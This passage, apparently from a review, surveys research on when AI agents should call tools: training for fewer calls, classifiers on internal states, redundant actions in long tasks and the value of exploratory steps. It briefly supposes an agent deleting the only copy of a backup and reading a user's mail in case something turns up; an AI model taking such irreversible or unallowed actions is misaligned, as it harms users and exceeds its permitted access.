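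A tool can keep a model from answering a question even if the model never calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from memory, with and without a related tool that couldn't help. The tool's presence cut the share of questions answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. A benefit test on each call would come too late to prevent this. Hiding irrelevant tools from the agent, as the gateway for intent certificates does, might work better.

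Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the overuse to training that rewards only correct answers. Such training doesn't penalize extra calls, and in their training runs the number of calls rose by up to 65%. Several teams have tried to correct this. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model reduce a successful run of each training task to its essential steps, used those steps to set a budget, and rewarded the agent for finishing within it. The table compares their results with those of two other teams.

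| Method | How the researchers judged need | Calls saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to prefer correct answers with few calls, 32B model (Zeng and colleagues) | 1,024 attempts per problem without tools | 82.8% | Up 3% |
| Rewarding efficiency as well as correctness, 7B model (Zeng and colleagues) | Many attempts during training | 66.7% | About the same |
| Reading the model's internal state, six models (Sun and colleagues) | An attempt without tools | 38% | Down 1.7 points |
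| Rewarding work within a fixed budget, 9B model (Ye and colleagues) | Steps in a shortened successful run | 58.6% | Down 0.4 points |
| The same, 27B model (Ye and colleagues) | The same | 51.2% | Up 6.1 points |

(The "B" stands for billions of parameters, a measure of a model's size.)

Large reductions in calls are clearly possible on these tasks, but not all of the calls removed were wasteful. A language model that graded Ye and colleagues' runs labeled 21% of the calls the 9B model stopped making as necessary. The 9B model also lost accuracy on each of four sets of shorter questions, where there was less to cut, including a drop from 75.8% to 63.2% on one set.

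Rewarding efficiency can also make an agent stop using tools almost completely. Ye and colleagues reproduced an earlier method that compares each attempt with the model's own shortest correct one, so the target gets shorter as the attempts do. Partway through training, the 27B model's average fell to 0.01 tool calls per attempt. Their own method avoided this by fixing the budget before training and giving no credit for calls saved by failing to gather evidence. A heavy impact penalty can have a similar effect.

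### Making the model judge its own need

These training methods don't require an agent to justify each call. Sun and colleagues came closer by making models reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Some of their 2,700 test tasks were easy enough to do without a tool, and others were nearly impossible.

When the instructions also said to use tools only if necessary, this reasoning step cut an average of 0.82 calls per task. But accuracy fell by 8.1 points on easy tasks and 23.2 on hard ones, because the models skipped calls they needed. Some of the loss came from a technical failure. Llama-3.3-70B often described the call it was about to make but then didn't make a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. However, the Qwen models also lost accuracy on hard tasks.

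The models' internal states were a better guide to whether a task needed a tool than their written reasoning was. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these states to predict that need. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Based on its prediction, they then started the model's response with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", or its opposite. The classifier added less than a millisecond per task.

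*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) separates two errors that this result reveals: misjudging whether a tool is necessary, and judging correctly but failing to act on that judgment. A benefit test that asks the agent for its opinion won't fix the second error if the agent's written answer is less accurate than the information already in its internal state.

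### Need is easier to predict than benefit

A model may need help that a tool can't provide. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore measured need and benefit separately. They ran seven models on each question without the tool, with a required tool call, and with the model free to decide whether to call. The benefit of the tool is the score with it minus the score without it, and a call is worthwhile only if this difference exceeds its cost. If at most *K* calls are allowed, the best plan uses them on the *K* questions with the largest positive differences.

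In one test, the models described people, places and other things that real users had asked about. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500 questions, and a web search improved its factual accuracy on 44% of those. It did well without help on the other 150, and searching made 32% of those answers worse.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it decided for itself and searched on 32% of questions. Taking the better of its answers with and without search for each question would have scored 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions. So searching on the right questions seems to matter more than searching less. But 0.94 is too high a target, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between attempts and selecting the better answer afterwards also selects some that were better by chance.

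Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the open models' internal states to predict need and benefit. The need classifier was usually better than the model's own judgment. On one set of arithmetic problems, it cut Gemma3-27B's calculator use from 94% of questions to 29% and raised its score from 0.56 to 0.59. GPT-OSS-120B had been searching too little on the search questions, and the classifier raised its search use from 30% of questions to 72% and its score from 0.72 to 0.76.

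Predicting benefit was much harder than predicting need, and the classifiers for it improved little on the models' own choices. Need depends on what the model knows, while benefit also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. This is a serious problem for a default-deny rule based on benefit, because the agent has to supply an estimate that neither it nor a trained classifier can make reliably.

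### Repeated steps in longer tasks

In longer tasks, much of the waste comes from repetition. Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs by two models on research-style questions and found at least one removable call in 83% of them. A grading model judged that 68% of all calls could have been dropped or merged without losing the evidence for the answer. Each needless call also adds processing for the rest of the run, because its result stays in the agent's working text and the model rereads it at every later step.

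*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a redundant action as one that neither advances an unfinished part of the task nor resolves an uncertainty the agent needs to resolve. In a simulated household, about half of an untrained 8B model's actions were redundant. The rate was 34% for an agent that kept written notes on its progress, but a fifth of all that agent's actions repeated one that had just failed. The researchers' own agent, which stores its memory as numbers instead of text and updates it after every result, had a rate of 16% and never repeated an action that had just failed.

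None of these agents had to show that an action would have a benefit before taking it, so better memory alone can prevent a lot of wasted actions. A low redundancy rate can also mislead, because an agent that gives up early has less opportunity to repeat itself. In a set of simulated science tasks, the note-keeping agent had a redundancy rate of 4.7%, compared with 9.5% for the new design, but it completed 61.5% of the tasks, while the new design completed 83.5%.

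Smaller corrections save less. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) scores each possible step by its expected benefit and cost. In its experiments, the agent processed 10.6% less text, with similar answer quality, when a check for steps that repeated earlier ones in different words was added. A useful action can also return more than the agent needs, such as a huge file opened for one passage. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) has a language model trim the excess afterwards, which a test applied before the action can't do.

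### Exploration that looks useless beforehand

The main objection to a benefit test is that it may block exploration. An agent that opens a folder to see what is in it makes no direct progress, and the folder is often irrelevant. If the test counts only direct progress, the agent can never look for a better plan than the one it started with.

A sound test has to include the value of information, which is how much better the agent's choice would be, on average, after looking:

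VOI = E[value of the best action after looking] − value of the best action now

In the earlier backup example, deletion would gain $20, but the 5% chance of losing the only copy made the expected loss $100. The best choice was to leave the backup alone, which is worth $0. Suppose the agent can first search for a second copy. With probability 0.95 it finds one and can safely delete the backup, gaining $20. Otherwise it leaves the backup alone. The search is therefore worth 0.95 × $20 = $19, even though the search itself frees no space.

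The second scan of an unchanged disk has no such value, because no result could change what the agent does next. Designers can keep "it might be useful" from justifying every action by requiring the agent to name a decision and a result that would change it. Reading the user's mail in case something turns up would fail this test, as it does under the ICO's rule against access to data that might prove useful later.

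A step that is useful only because of later steps is harder to value. Suppose the second copy might be on an external drive that the agent must first connect. Connecting the drive reveals nothing by itself, so a test that looks one step ahead would block it, even though connecting and searching the drive may together be worth nearly $19. Russell and Wefald showed that assuming only one more step is "untenable in general", despite their program's success at Othello. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that a one-step test never continues a search that the best policy would end. The test can still stop a search too early.

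One way around this is to justify a whole period of exploration instead of each step. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gives an agent a fixed number of steps to explore without a goal, then has it summarise what it learned and use the summary when it starts the task. A strict benefit test on each step would probably refuse many of these exploratory steps. *Selecting Computations* suggests how large the allowance could be, since it proves that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. If knowing everything relevant about the backup is worth $19 and each look costs 50 cents, the agent should take no more than 38 looks on average.

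Language models can apply such rules when given the probabilities. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on a puzzle with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could open a box to check it, which multiplied the reward by a factor γ below 1, or commit to a box at once. The best rule is to commit when the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. The model followed the best strategy in 94% of games with the probabilities and 23% without them. Much of the gap was unavoidable, because nobody could apply the rule without knowing the probabilities.

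The gains were smaller on more realistic tasks, where the probabilities were estimates. In one task, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could guess from the file's name or find out with a test. An agent trained only by reward always tested first, however large the penalty for testing. With estimated probabilities, the trained agent sometimes skipped the test when the penalty was large, but its average reward rose only from 0.259 to 0.268. The format option estimated to be most likely was correct 67% of the time, about as often as the file names allowed.
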